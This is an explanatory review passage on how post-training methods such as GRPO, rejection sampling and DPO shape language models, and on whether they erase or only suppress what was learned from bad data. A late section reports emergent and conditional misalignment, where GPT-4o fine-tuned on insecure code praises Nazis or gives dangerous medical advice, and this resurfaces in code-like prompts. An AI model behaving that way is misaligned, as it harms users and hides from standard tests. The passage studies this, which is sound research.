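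If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is the sum of the answers' contributions, each multiplied by its advantage, so it is also zero unless the developer uses a KL penalty. Under GRPO, the model therefore learns nothing from prompts it always or never solves. Rejection sampling also skips prompts with no correct answers, but when all eight answers are correct, it trains the model on all of them.

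### A comparison on a counting task

Because of this automatic selection of prompts, GRPO's success might come from its data rather than its training objective. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) tested that explanation by giving both methods the same prompts and checking program. Chaudhry registered the main hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before the first training run in September 2026.

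The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights. Both methods used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. Each problem gives a range of whole numbers to filter, transform and reduce to a single result. For example, one problem is to take the multiples of 8 between 3 and 51, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and find the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

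Chaudhry sampled eight answers to each problem from the base model to measure difficulty, then built three prompt sets. The easy set had 100 problems that the base model solved at least six times out of eight. The mixed set had 100 problems of all difficulties. The curated set had the 73 mixed problems with one to seven correct answers, which would give GRPO a training signal.

For rejection sampling, Chaudhry had the base model write 192 answers per prompt, then fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight fresh answers to eight prompts. Rejection sampling benefited from a 27-run search for good training settings, while GRPO used a single published recipe with small changes. Chaudhry ran each combination of method and prompt set three times, with different random seeds.

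The table gives the main results on the curated prompts. Single-answer accuracy is the share of 300 new problems that the model solved when it always chose the most probable next token. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight random answers to each of the same problems. The last column gives the share of 100 problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Model | Single answer | Sampled answers | pass@64 |
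|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |

GRPO beat one round of rejection sampling by 10.9 points, with a 95% interval from 6.7 to 15.1. It scored higher in all three pairs of runs. After seeing the test results, Chaudhry also compared the methods on the easy and mixed prompts, where both had the same number of sampled answers. The gaps there were 8.4 and 9.2 points. Most of GRPO's gain over the base model on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems.

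Rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower when restricted to the curated prompts than on the full mixed set, although Chaudhry had predicted that the restriction would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Choosing the right prompts was therefore not enough, but the kept answers were still spread very unevenly across prompts. In the mixed set, for instance, only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers came from hard prompts.

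Stale answers explain part of the gap. In the three-round version, the updated model wrote the answers for each new round, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. Several differences together account for the other 7.7 points. GRPO learned from failures, compared answers within a group, refreshed its answers 300 times instead of three, used a larger learning rate and sampled more answers. Even the 3.2-point gain is uncertain, because testing the same model on another machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

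Chaudhry also ran GRPO on the mixed prompts with uninformative rewards. A random reward cut single-answer accuracy to 47.7%, and a format reward, given just for stating a final answer, resulted in 63.7%. But the format reward raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%, more than any version of rejection sampling did. Some of the sampled gains in the table could therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning.

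This single-author paper tests one base model on one synthetic task. Its rejection sampling kept every correct answer, even when many came from the same easy prompt, and a more balanced selection might have done better. GRPO's answers grew longer, and any answer that reached the length limit counted as wrong. On a harder test set, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results.

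### Why other studies found a smaller gap

In a larger experiment with about 860,000 mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found almost no gap between GRPO and an improved form of rejection sampling. The improved form adds PPO-style corrections for changes in the model while it trains on a batch. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on three mathematics benchmarks. The base model averaged 23.6%, plain rejection sampling 52.3%, the improved form 56.1% and GRPO 56.3%. On a smaller Llama model, the improved form scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

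Their rejection sampling drew new answers from the current model at every iteration, while Chaudhry's version used only one round. Chaudhry did not test refreshing the answers that often and does not claim to contradict their results. Together, the two studies suggest that filtering can come close to reinforcement learning when the answers come from the model as it improves, and that filtering a fixed collection from the old model may fall short.

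Xiong and colleagues found that rejection sampling improved faster at first, but training only on correct answers quickly reduced the variety of the model's answers, and GRPO eventually overtook it. They also found that most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, came from automatically skipping prompts for which every answer was wrong. On those prompts, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 for each wrong answer makes all of the answers less likely without an example of a correct answer to learn from.

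In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer is either right or wrong and that every token in it gets the same credit. They also leave out the KL penalty and PPO's limit on large updates. With these simplifications, GRPO reduces algebraically to fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with positive weights on the correct ones and negative weights on the wrong ones. In their experiments on school mathematics and a number puzzle, this kind of fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO.

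Their version of filtering trains the model away from wrong answers instead of discarding them. Whether GRPO is "only a filter" therefore depends partly on whether "filter" includes learning from wrong answers. Chaudhry cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that tested penalising wrong answers and reinforcing correct ones separately. Penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO. Reinforcing correct answers alone improved results on single attempts, but the model solved fewer problems when it had many attempts.

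*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim that supervised and reinforcement-learning post-training are effectively equivalent. It infers this from finding similar patterns of weight change after both. But models with similar overall patterns in their weights can still behave differently in important ways, and Chaudhry's two methods produced clearly different accuracy on hard problems.

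### Does reinforcement learning narrow or widen what a model can do?

Chaudhry's base model solved 98.0% of 100 problems at least once in 64 attempts, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%. GRPO made the model more reliable without increasing the number of problems it solved within 64 attempts. A large gain in reliability doesn't require new ability. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and training can make it solve that problem consistently.

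Many researchers describe this as sharpening. Pass@1, the accuracy of a single attempt, rises, while pass@k for a large k stays the same or falls. Chaudhry's result fits this pattern, as does a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that Chaudhry cites. But Chaudhry's result is a weak test of whether GRPO can widen the range of problems a model can solve, because the base model left only two of the 100 problems unsolved.

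In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) studied much weaker models. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint they trained one version with GRPO, one with SFT on worked solutions, and one with SFT followed by GRPO. The GRPO reward depended mainly on the final answer, with a small bonus for correct format.

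Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in pretraining. After 4 billion tokens, it raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32 substantially. From 10 billion tokens onwards, GRPO alone matched SFT followed by GRPO on pass@1, although the GRPO-only model was never trained on worked solutions.

The usual narrowing appeared only when SFT came first. SFT raised pass@32, and GRPO then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reinforcement learning mostly refined what the model had learned from them. Without SFT, the model had to find its own solutions and learned to solve more problems.

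The early gains depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the headline results come from the successful ones. One failed run had almost the same training reward as a successful one, but on held-out problems it earned reward only for correct format. The base checkpoints also needed eight worked examples in the prompt, while the trained models needed none, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right format.

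SFT can also widen a model's range. The main SFT runs used one solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat direct GRPO on pass@8 and pass@32. A varied set of good demonstrations can therefore widen a model's range more than its own trial and error, although few developers have that many solutions to each problem.

Bansal and colleagues also combined the two methods, applying the average of a GRPO update and an SFT update at each step. This gave the best pass@32 of any recipe with one solution per problem, but a lower pass@1 than GRPO or SFT alone.

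On MATH, a harder test based on competition problems, GRPO alone did worse than SFT followed by GRPO. Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies. A model with 4 billion weights, pretrained on the same text, started from a higher score but gained no more from GRPO than the smaller model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from GRPO, and GRPO alone then matched SFT.

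The added text changed both the subject mix and the total amount of data, and no comparison model was trained on 10 billion extra tokens of general text. Even so, the result shows that earlier training can strongly affect what reinforcement learning achieves later. Checkpoints that solved more test problems before GRPO generally also solved more after it.

Chaudhry's result and this one don't conflict. A base model that can already solve nearly everything in a test can improve little except in reliability, whereas an early checkpoint can improve much more. Bansal and colleagues tested only GRPO, on small models with an unusually mathematical pretraining mix, so it is unclear how much widening would occur in the largest models.

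### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The dispute revives the superficial alignment hypothesis, *LIMA*'s 2023 claim that alignment teaches a model little beyond format. The paper's main evidence was that fine-tuning on just 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a capable assistant. Other researchers later supported the hypothesis by changing only a few weights or using only a well-designed prompt. Critics, including Lambert, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more post-training.

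Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both sides used terms such as "knowledge" too loosely. They replace them with a measurement of how much extra information a model needs to perform a task at a given level:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

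Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the required score and $\theta$ the model's weights. $P$ is a program that may use the model, and the complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches the score. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of weight changes, so the measure puts different kinds of adaptation on one scale. The restated hypothesis is that, on many tasks, a short program can reach a high score with a pretrained model but would have to be long without one.

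Some of the programs that Vergara-Browne and colleagues found were tiny. One of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a smaller open model, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its highest GSM8K score.

Post-training made high scores reachable with much shorter programs. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training also raised the best score itself, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach.

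These figures are upper bounds, because nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. Post-training for both models also included GSM8K training data, which could explain part of the change. The measurements cover post-training as a whole, so they don't isolate any contribution from RLHF.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as everything it can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, search and training. Under their definition, training elicits an ability if it makes behaviour within this range more common, and creates one if it extends the range. The definition needs a budget because a model has some chance of producing almost any answer.

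By this standard, Chaudhry's GRPO models show elicitation, since the base model could already solve nearly all the problems with enough attempts. Li and Liu also argue that reinforcement learning should be compared with fine-tuning on reward-selected answers, the comparison Chaudhry made, because beating ordinary SFT doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created an ability. SFT can create abilities if its examples come from a stronger model or an extensive search.

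One objection is that a program can reward a correct strategy that no human ever demonstrated. Li and Liu accept that reinforcement learning can help create abilities in this way, but they attribute the new abilities to whatever first lets the model reach the strategy, such as search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps.

However, the distinction between creating an ability and eliciting it depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The rise in pass@32 that Bansal and colleagues found counts as creation if the limit is 32 attempts, but it could count as elicitation if the early checkpoint would have solved the same problems in 10,000. Li and Liu acknowledge that there is no single correct way to measure accessible support. A claim that post-training only brings out existing abilities is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts were allowed when testing for them.

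### What carries over to RLHF

With a learned reward model, rejection sampling still makes poor answers rarer. In the router example, if the developer samples four replies from the reference model and keeps the highest-scoring one, the kept reply is good 59% of the time, middling 40% and junk 0.8%. This is similar to the ideal RLHF result with a moderate KL penalty. But the filter uses only the order of the scores, while RLHF also uses the size of the differences between them. Under the filter, a reply that scores far below the others loses no more probability than one that scores slightly below them.

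GRPO's treatment of a group of uniformly bad answers also depends on whether a program or a reward model scores them. A program gives eight wrong answers the same reward, so GRPO does not learn from them. A reward model would almost never give eight insulting replies exactly the same score. If seven scored −1.1 and one −1.0, GRPO would give the slightly better insult an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones. Rejection sampling has a similar weakness when it keeps the highest-ranked answer to every prompt, as in the version that *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes, because the model would still train on one of the insulting replies.

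Llama 2 offers a practical but uncontrolled comparison of rejection sampling and PPO, both using learned reward models. Meta first used rejection sampling alone, which reduced the number of low-scoring answers, and then applied PPO to the improved model. This doesn't show how PPO would have performed from the same starting point as rejection sampling.

Li and Liu give a theoretical reason to expect some of the RLVR findings to apply to RLHF. When a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, both methods reweight answers that the model could already produce, whether the reward comes from a program or from human preferences. RLHF's results should therefore also depend on the starting model, but the size of GRPO's lead on a counting task may not apply to RLHF.

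Filtering and reinforcement learning may differ more in their side effects. Bansal and colleagues found that GRPO left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. But PPO with a learned reward lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public benchmarks, an effect known as an alignment tax.

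## What happens inside the model to what it learned from bad data?

If a model answers more politely after RLHF, the training may have erased what it learned from bad text or only suppressed it. To tell which, researchers have to define removal and look inside the network.

### The retraining standard

The definition comes from machine unlearning, a field that tries to make trained models forget chosen data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only when the resulting model matches one trained from scratch without that data. If $D$ is the full training set and $F$ the documents to forget, the requirement is

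$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after the attempted removal, and $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is the model retrained without the documents. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different weights, so the comparison is between the distributions of possible models, written $\mathcal{L}$. The distance can be measured between weights or between answers, and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed.

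By this standard, a refusal doesn't count as forgetting. Yoon and colleagues classify DPO that teaches a model to prefer refusals as alignment, because it changes when the model declines to answer without necessarily changing what it has learned. Training a model to refuse can even move it further from the standard. A model trained without insults would still answer the router question, so a model that refuses all such questions resembles it less than one that answers them politely.

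Bad text can also affect more than whether a model reproduces it. Yoon and colleagues describe a model trained on unauthorised worked solutions in mathematics. The solutions still influence the model if they help it solve other hard problems, even when it no longer answers the questions in that dataset.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) use "untraining" for undoing the effect of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour those examples represent. The claim that RLHF cleans up bad data is about unlearning, which is harder, because it covers all insulting posts and not just the router reply.

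Under either version, the model may still be able to produce an insult. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the forgotten examples may still get some of them right by generalising from the remaining data. For example, a model that never saw an abusive forum post could learn to write insults from the dialogue in novels. Finding an ability after RLHF therefore doesn't prove that bad documents left it there. Proving that would require a comparison with a retrained model, which is expensive to produce, and most studies of the internals of preference-trained models don't make this comparison.

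### Toxic components after DPO

The best-known of these studies is Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They examined GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, before and after DPO. For each token, the model keeps an internal state of 1,024 numbers, which 24 layers update in turn. Part of each layer consists of 4,096 neurons, which together add the following to the state $x$:

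$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The key determines how strongly the neuron activates for a given state. The neuron then adds its value to the state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less. The function $\sigma$ keeps the activation close to zero unless the key and the state match.

To find the neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic comments from the model's final internal states. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They picked the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe. Most of those they list promoted curses and insults. When they subtracted one of these vectors from the final state, the average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vector could influence toxic output.

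DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the score further, to 0.208, but hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Their cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99, where 1 means exactly the same direction, as it did for all the model's other parameters. The toxic neurons activated less because tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the internal state, which moved it out of the region where those neurons' keys respond. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the ability to write toxic text rather than removing it. They and several other groups have also brought suppressed behaviour back, which supports that conclusion.

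A follow-up with Lee as a co-author corrected part of this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. In each model before DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause, this should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity, but it reproduced 24% in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral and about 3% in Llama and Gemma.

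The rest came from small shifts across the other neurons. Just over half of all neurons moved the state away from toxicity after DPO, and the others moved it towards toxicity by a smaller total amount. When Yang and colleagues transferred the shifts of all the neurons that reduced toxicity, two models became less toxic than after DPO, and the other two came close to the DPO result. The value vectors were again nearly unchanged in all four models, so the correction changes the explanation of how the bypass works but not the main conclusion.

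Both studies define toxicity narrowly, mostly as cursing and crude insults. The toxic half of each training pair also came from using a toxicity probe to steer GPT-2, so the training data and the measurement relied on the same definition of toxicity. The model might produce contempt in civil language through different parts of the network. Both studies also used DPO, so applying their findings to RLHF proper is an inference from the two methods' similar aims.

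### How many weights change

Studies of the weights seem to support this. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% after ordinary SFT.

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
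|---|---|---|
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3, 8 billion weights | 81.4% |
| DPO after SFT | Tülu 3, 70 billion weights | 95.2% |
| GRPO | DeepSeekMath, 7 billion weights | 68.5% |
| GRPO without SFT | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own selected answers | Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion weights | 91.2% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers | Zephyr, 7 billion weights | under 8% |

The last two rows suggest that the source of the answers matters more than the training method. Even supervised fine-tuning changes few weights when the model trains on text it might have written itself, while DPO changes most of them when the text is unfamiliar. The KL penalty made almost no difference, as GRPO left 69.8% of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The only PPO model in the comparison was a mathematics model, so the closest evidence on RLHF comes from DPO and related preference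 methods.

Part of the effect comes from bfloat16, the compact number format in which the models store their weights. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight's size. A weight of 0.5 must move by roughly 0.002 before the stored number changes, and the small learning rates of reinforcement learning rarely move it that far in one step. The paper cites a 2025 finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that training entirely in a more precise format eliminates the sparsity.

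*The Path Not Taken* (2025), which covers RLVR, likewise treats the sparsity as a surface sign of an underlying pattern. For a given starting model, reinforcement learning consistently makes its visible changes in the same regions of the network, even with different data, and rounding hides smaller changes elsewhere. The share of unchanged weights also depends on when training stops. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that it falls as RLVR continues, and Mukherjee and colleagues saw it fall in one run, then level off at around 80%.

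### Why a few changed weights can matter

Even 5 per cent of a model with 7 billion weights is 350 million weights. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes in all layers and in nearly every weight matrix. The changes to each matrix were also almost full-rank, which means that they could alter the matrix's response to nearly any input.

Small changes also add up. Suppose a token's score is the sum of 4,096 products, each of a weight and an input, and training raises 5% of those weights by 0.01. If the matching inputs are all 1, the score rises by about 2.05. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the token's odds relative to any other token rise about eightfold. In a real network the inputs vary, but training selects changes whose effects reinforce each other. The first words of an answer influence all later words, so a reply that opens with a courteous phrase instead of a sneer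 usually continues differently.

GPT-2 medium is a practical example of this, since DPO more than halved its toxicity score while barely changing any parameter. The number of changed weights is therefore not enough to determine whether bad data still influences a model. The changed 5% could include the weights that matter most for insults, and SFT can alter nearly every weight without erasing anything in particular. Sparse updates are consistent with both a bypass and a precise deletion.

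### Problem vocabulary in the output layer

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) looked for traces of bad data directly in the weights. The study analysed the output layer, the last matrix in a language model, which turns the final internal state into a score for every token. Singular value decomposition breaks this matrix into directions, ordered by strength. For each of the 30 strongest directions, Miyashita listed the 20 tokens whose scores rise most when the internal state points that way.

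In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, several directions grouped tokens that Miyashita considered too offensive to print. These directions appeared in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, and their tokens clustered about as tightly in each. Post-training changed other parts of the same layer considerably, turning some groups of brackets and punctuation into groups of words from several languages. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, the layer was almost identical before and after post-training, and Miyashita found no offensive groups in either version.

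The problem vocabulary in Qwen was clearly there before post-training. Miyashita concludes that RLHF doesn't remove it, but comparing base and instruction-tuned models shows the effect of all post-training, not RLHF alone. The finding also rests on one small model, and readers can't check whether the vocabulary is objectionable because it is unpublished.

The output layer is also a poor place to look for evidence of forgetting. It needs a row for every token in the vocabulary, including slurs, and a model needs those rows even to recognise or quote an offensive word. A direction that groups such words shows the model has learned they are related, but it is weak evidence of how often the model uses them. A model trained on carefully filtered text might group them too.

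### A pull back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to outlast later correction. It treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token that the model predicts with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions make the compressed text shorter, so training a model to predict text is equivalent to training it to compress text.

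Suppose that a model compresses a large pretraining dataset $D_1$ and a small alignment dataset $D_2$ together, and that someone then adds an even smaller third dataset $D_3$. The model has limited capacity, so it compresses both of the older datasets slightly worse. Ji and colleagues derive how the damage is shared:

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \qquad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

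The symbols $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ measure how badly the model compresses the pretraining and alignment data, adjusted to be comparable, and $\Theta$ means "proportional to, up to a constant factor". If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger, new training damages the fit to the alignment data on the order of a thousand times faster than the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity and compare the datasets to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring more.

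The derivation assumes that text consists only of zeros and ones, that all possible responses form a branching tree, and that the model captures this tree perfectly down to a certain depth and nothing below it. It also assumes that the datasets don't overlap and that the probabilities within each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this last assumption as the main theoretical limitation of their work.

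More seriously, the argument pools all the data and ignores its order. Real training happens in stages, and the latest stage can have an influence out of proportion to its size, as about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations had on GPT-3. RLHF fits the argument even less well, because it maximises a reward rather than compressing a fixed set of answers. The theorem therefore describes a simplified system that may or may not resemble a chat model.

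Ji and colleagues supported the theory with fine-tuning experiments. In one, they trained Llama models in three steps and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although the smallest gap was only 0.1719 against 0.1721. A simpler explanation is that a later checkpoint has already passed through the earlier state, so it can return there easily whatever the size of the pretraining data.

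In another experiment, models trained on a larger number of positive film reviews lost their positive tone faster when they were then trained on negative ones, and they ended up more negative. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Elasticity predicts this, but training on negative reviews also teaches a negative tone directly, so it is hard to tell a return to pretraining behaviour from ordinary learning. All the experiments used SFT. They show that later training can easily displace alignment, but they are weaker evidence that pretraining causes models to revert.

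### Changes in how a model uses what it represents

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found effects of post-training well before the end of the network. If post-training were only a thin layer over an untouched base model, its effects should appear late, just before the answer. He compared six open base models with their post-trained versions on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. He used probes to test whether the models' internal states contained this information, and compared the results with the models' own answers.

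The probes separated the two kinds of text well, so the information was present in the models, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in reverse. Post-training made the answers worse on average, lowering their sensitivity by 0.34. Sensitivity is zero when a judge can't tell two classes apart and negative when the judge gets them backwards.

Laubrock could locate the change in two models because they had published checkpoints from each stage of post-training. He joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another to see which combination produced the changed answers. This suggested that the change came from the early layers. He also copied internal states between checkpoints at selected positions in the prompt. From the middle of the network onwards, states from the question and the answer position transferred the change, but states from the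 text itself did not. Post-training had mainly changed how the later parts of the prompt used the text. In one of the two models, the representation of the text also contributed below the middle of the network.

On another task, post-training improved the answers. Probes could identify almost perfectly whether negated statements were true, even in base models that didn't use that information in their answers, and post-training led those models to use it. The change depended on the middle layers. The representation of the statement itself contributed in all four models that Laubrock traced, strongly in one.

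These results suggest that post-training affects more than the final steps of processing, although they largely agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge. They give little support to erasure, because the probes could still read the relevant information after post-training. In the router example, a post-trained model might still represent a reply as contemptuous but use that information differently. Lee and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where changes in earlier layers kept the model's internal state away from toxic neurons that remained intact.

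The connection to bad data is indirect. Neither of Laubrock's main tasks involves such data, and in the two models with separate checkpoints, authorship judgements changed during SFT, before any preference training. Still, interventions of this kind can show which internal changes cause the answers to change, which counting altered weights cannot do.

### Bad behaviour that remains in some contexts

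A model can also keep an effect of bad data that appears only in certain situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier discovery of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. Such a model may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, although its fine-tuning examples contained only code.

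Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. On eight standard test questions, the model's rate of misaligned answers fell to about 0.1%. When they asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python strings, which resembles the original code training, the rate rose to 0.41%, mostly because of two questions. Without any of this fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same instruction.

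This comparison comes closer to the retraining standard than the studies of weights and neurons, because the unmodified GPT-4o never went through the insecure-code training. The match is inexact because that model also lacked the later training on good conversations. The remaining effect is small. With 100 answers per question and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. The later good data removed nearly all the visible misbehaviour, including most of it in the coding context, but the model still didn't behave like one that had never seen the bad code.

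Mixing the good and bad examples in a single training set hid much more of the misalignment. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of questions asked in the coding format. In the ordinary format, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. Pretraining also mixes a little bad text with a lot of good text, so a standard test could miss the effect of the bad text if the test prompts don't resemble it. Catching that effect in the router example would mean testing the model in the middle of a simulated forum argument as well as with a polite question.

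In these experiments, however, the bad data entered during fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples can have a strong effect, and the correction used SFT. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues which found that, after RLHF, models were misaligned only in certain contexts, so preference training doesn't reliably prevent the problem either.

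## Does the quality of pretraining data still show after post-training?

Comparing models' behaviour is a more direct test than comparing their weights or neurons, provided that the models differ only in their earlier data and go through the same post-training. Pretraining several models is expensive, so few groups have done it. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, avoided most of the cost by training finished models further on bad text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained whole models on different data. The first group used SFT for post-training and the second used SFT and DPO, so neither tested RLHF proper.

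### Junk posts from X

Xing and colleagues started with four open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters that their developers had already instruction-tuned. They resumed next-token training for three passes over about 1.2 million tokens of Twitter/X posts. They then gave every model the same SFT on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a 2023 instruction dataset.

The study defined junk in two ways, one based on engagement and one on content. Under the engagement definition, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the content definition, GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into high-quality ones and junk such as clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasting. Its labels agreed with human annotators' labels 76% of the time. The engagement definition is an unusual standard of quality, since a long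 insult with no engagement would count as control data.

The clearest results come from Llama 3 8B. As the share of engagement junk rose from 0% to 100%, the model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 72.1% to 57.2% when it was prompted to reason step by step. Its score for picking out the common words in a long text fell from 83.7 to 52.3. Content junk did less harm, lowering ARC-Challenge accuracy from 76.6% to 67.7%, and including just 20% control posts in the mix prevented that loss.

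Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the same reasoning test, engagement junk lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 4.5 points and Qwen3 4B's by 3.9 points.

Some of this damage comes from resuming training on almost any text. Llama scored 77.2% on ARC-Challenge when it was trained on the Alpaca examples without any posts. The same amount of training on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, lowered the score to 66.6%, about half of the 20-point fall to 57.2%. Randomly chosen posts gave almost the same score, 66.8%.

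On long texts, by contrast, training on random posts did most of the harm that training on engagement junk did. On RULER, a set of long-context tasks that includes the common-words task, the model scored 93.9 without further pretraining, 90.3 after C4, 76.4 after random posts and 71.0 after engagement junk.

The study became known partly for a personality questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score on it rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, and to 39.7 after training on the control posts. Qwen2.5 7B's score stayed near 1 or below after training on either kind of post.

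### Did later training close the gap?

If a junk-trained model improves after SFT, the SFT may have undone the effect of the junk, or it may help any model by the same amount. The control model shows which. Let $J$ be the junk model's score and $C$ the control model's. The share of the gap that later training closes is

$$1 - \frac{C_{\text{after}} - J_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}} - J_{\text{before}}}$$

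The result is 1 if the gap disappears, 0 if it stays the same and negative if it grows. Xing and colleagues published the scores needed to calculate this for Llama 3 8B and engagement junk, from a separate set of runs. The ARC results here are without step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Junk model, before → after SFT | Control model, before → after SFT | Gap before | Gap after | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
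| ARC-Challenge | 36.60 → 40.87 | 41.81 → 47.95 | 5.2 | 7.1 | −36% |
| ARC-Easy | 65.32 → 72.10 | 71.59 → 79.34 | 6.3 | 7.2 | −15% |
| RULER | 29.58 → 71.75 | 80.66 → 90.94 | 51.1 | 19.2 | 62% |

On ARC-Challenge, SFT raised the junk model's score by 4.3 points and the control model's by 6.1 points with the same examples, so the gap between them widened by 1.8 points. Chance could move the gap by two or three points on a test of 1,172 questions, so the widening may not be real, but there is no sign that the gap closed.

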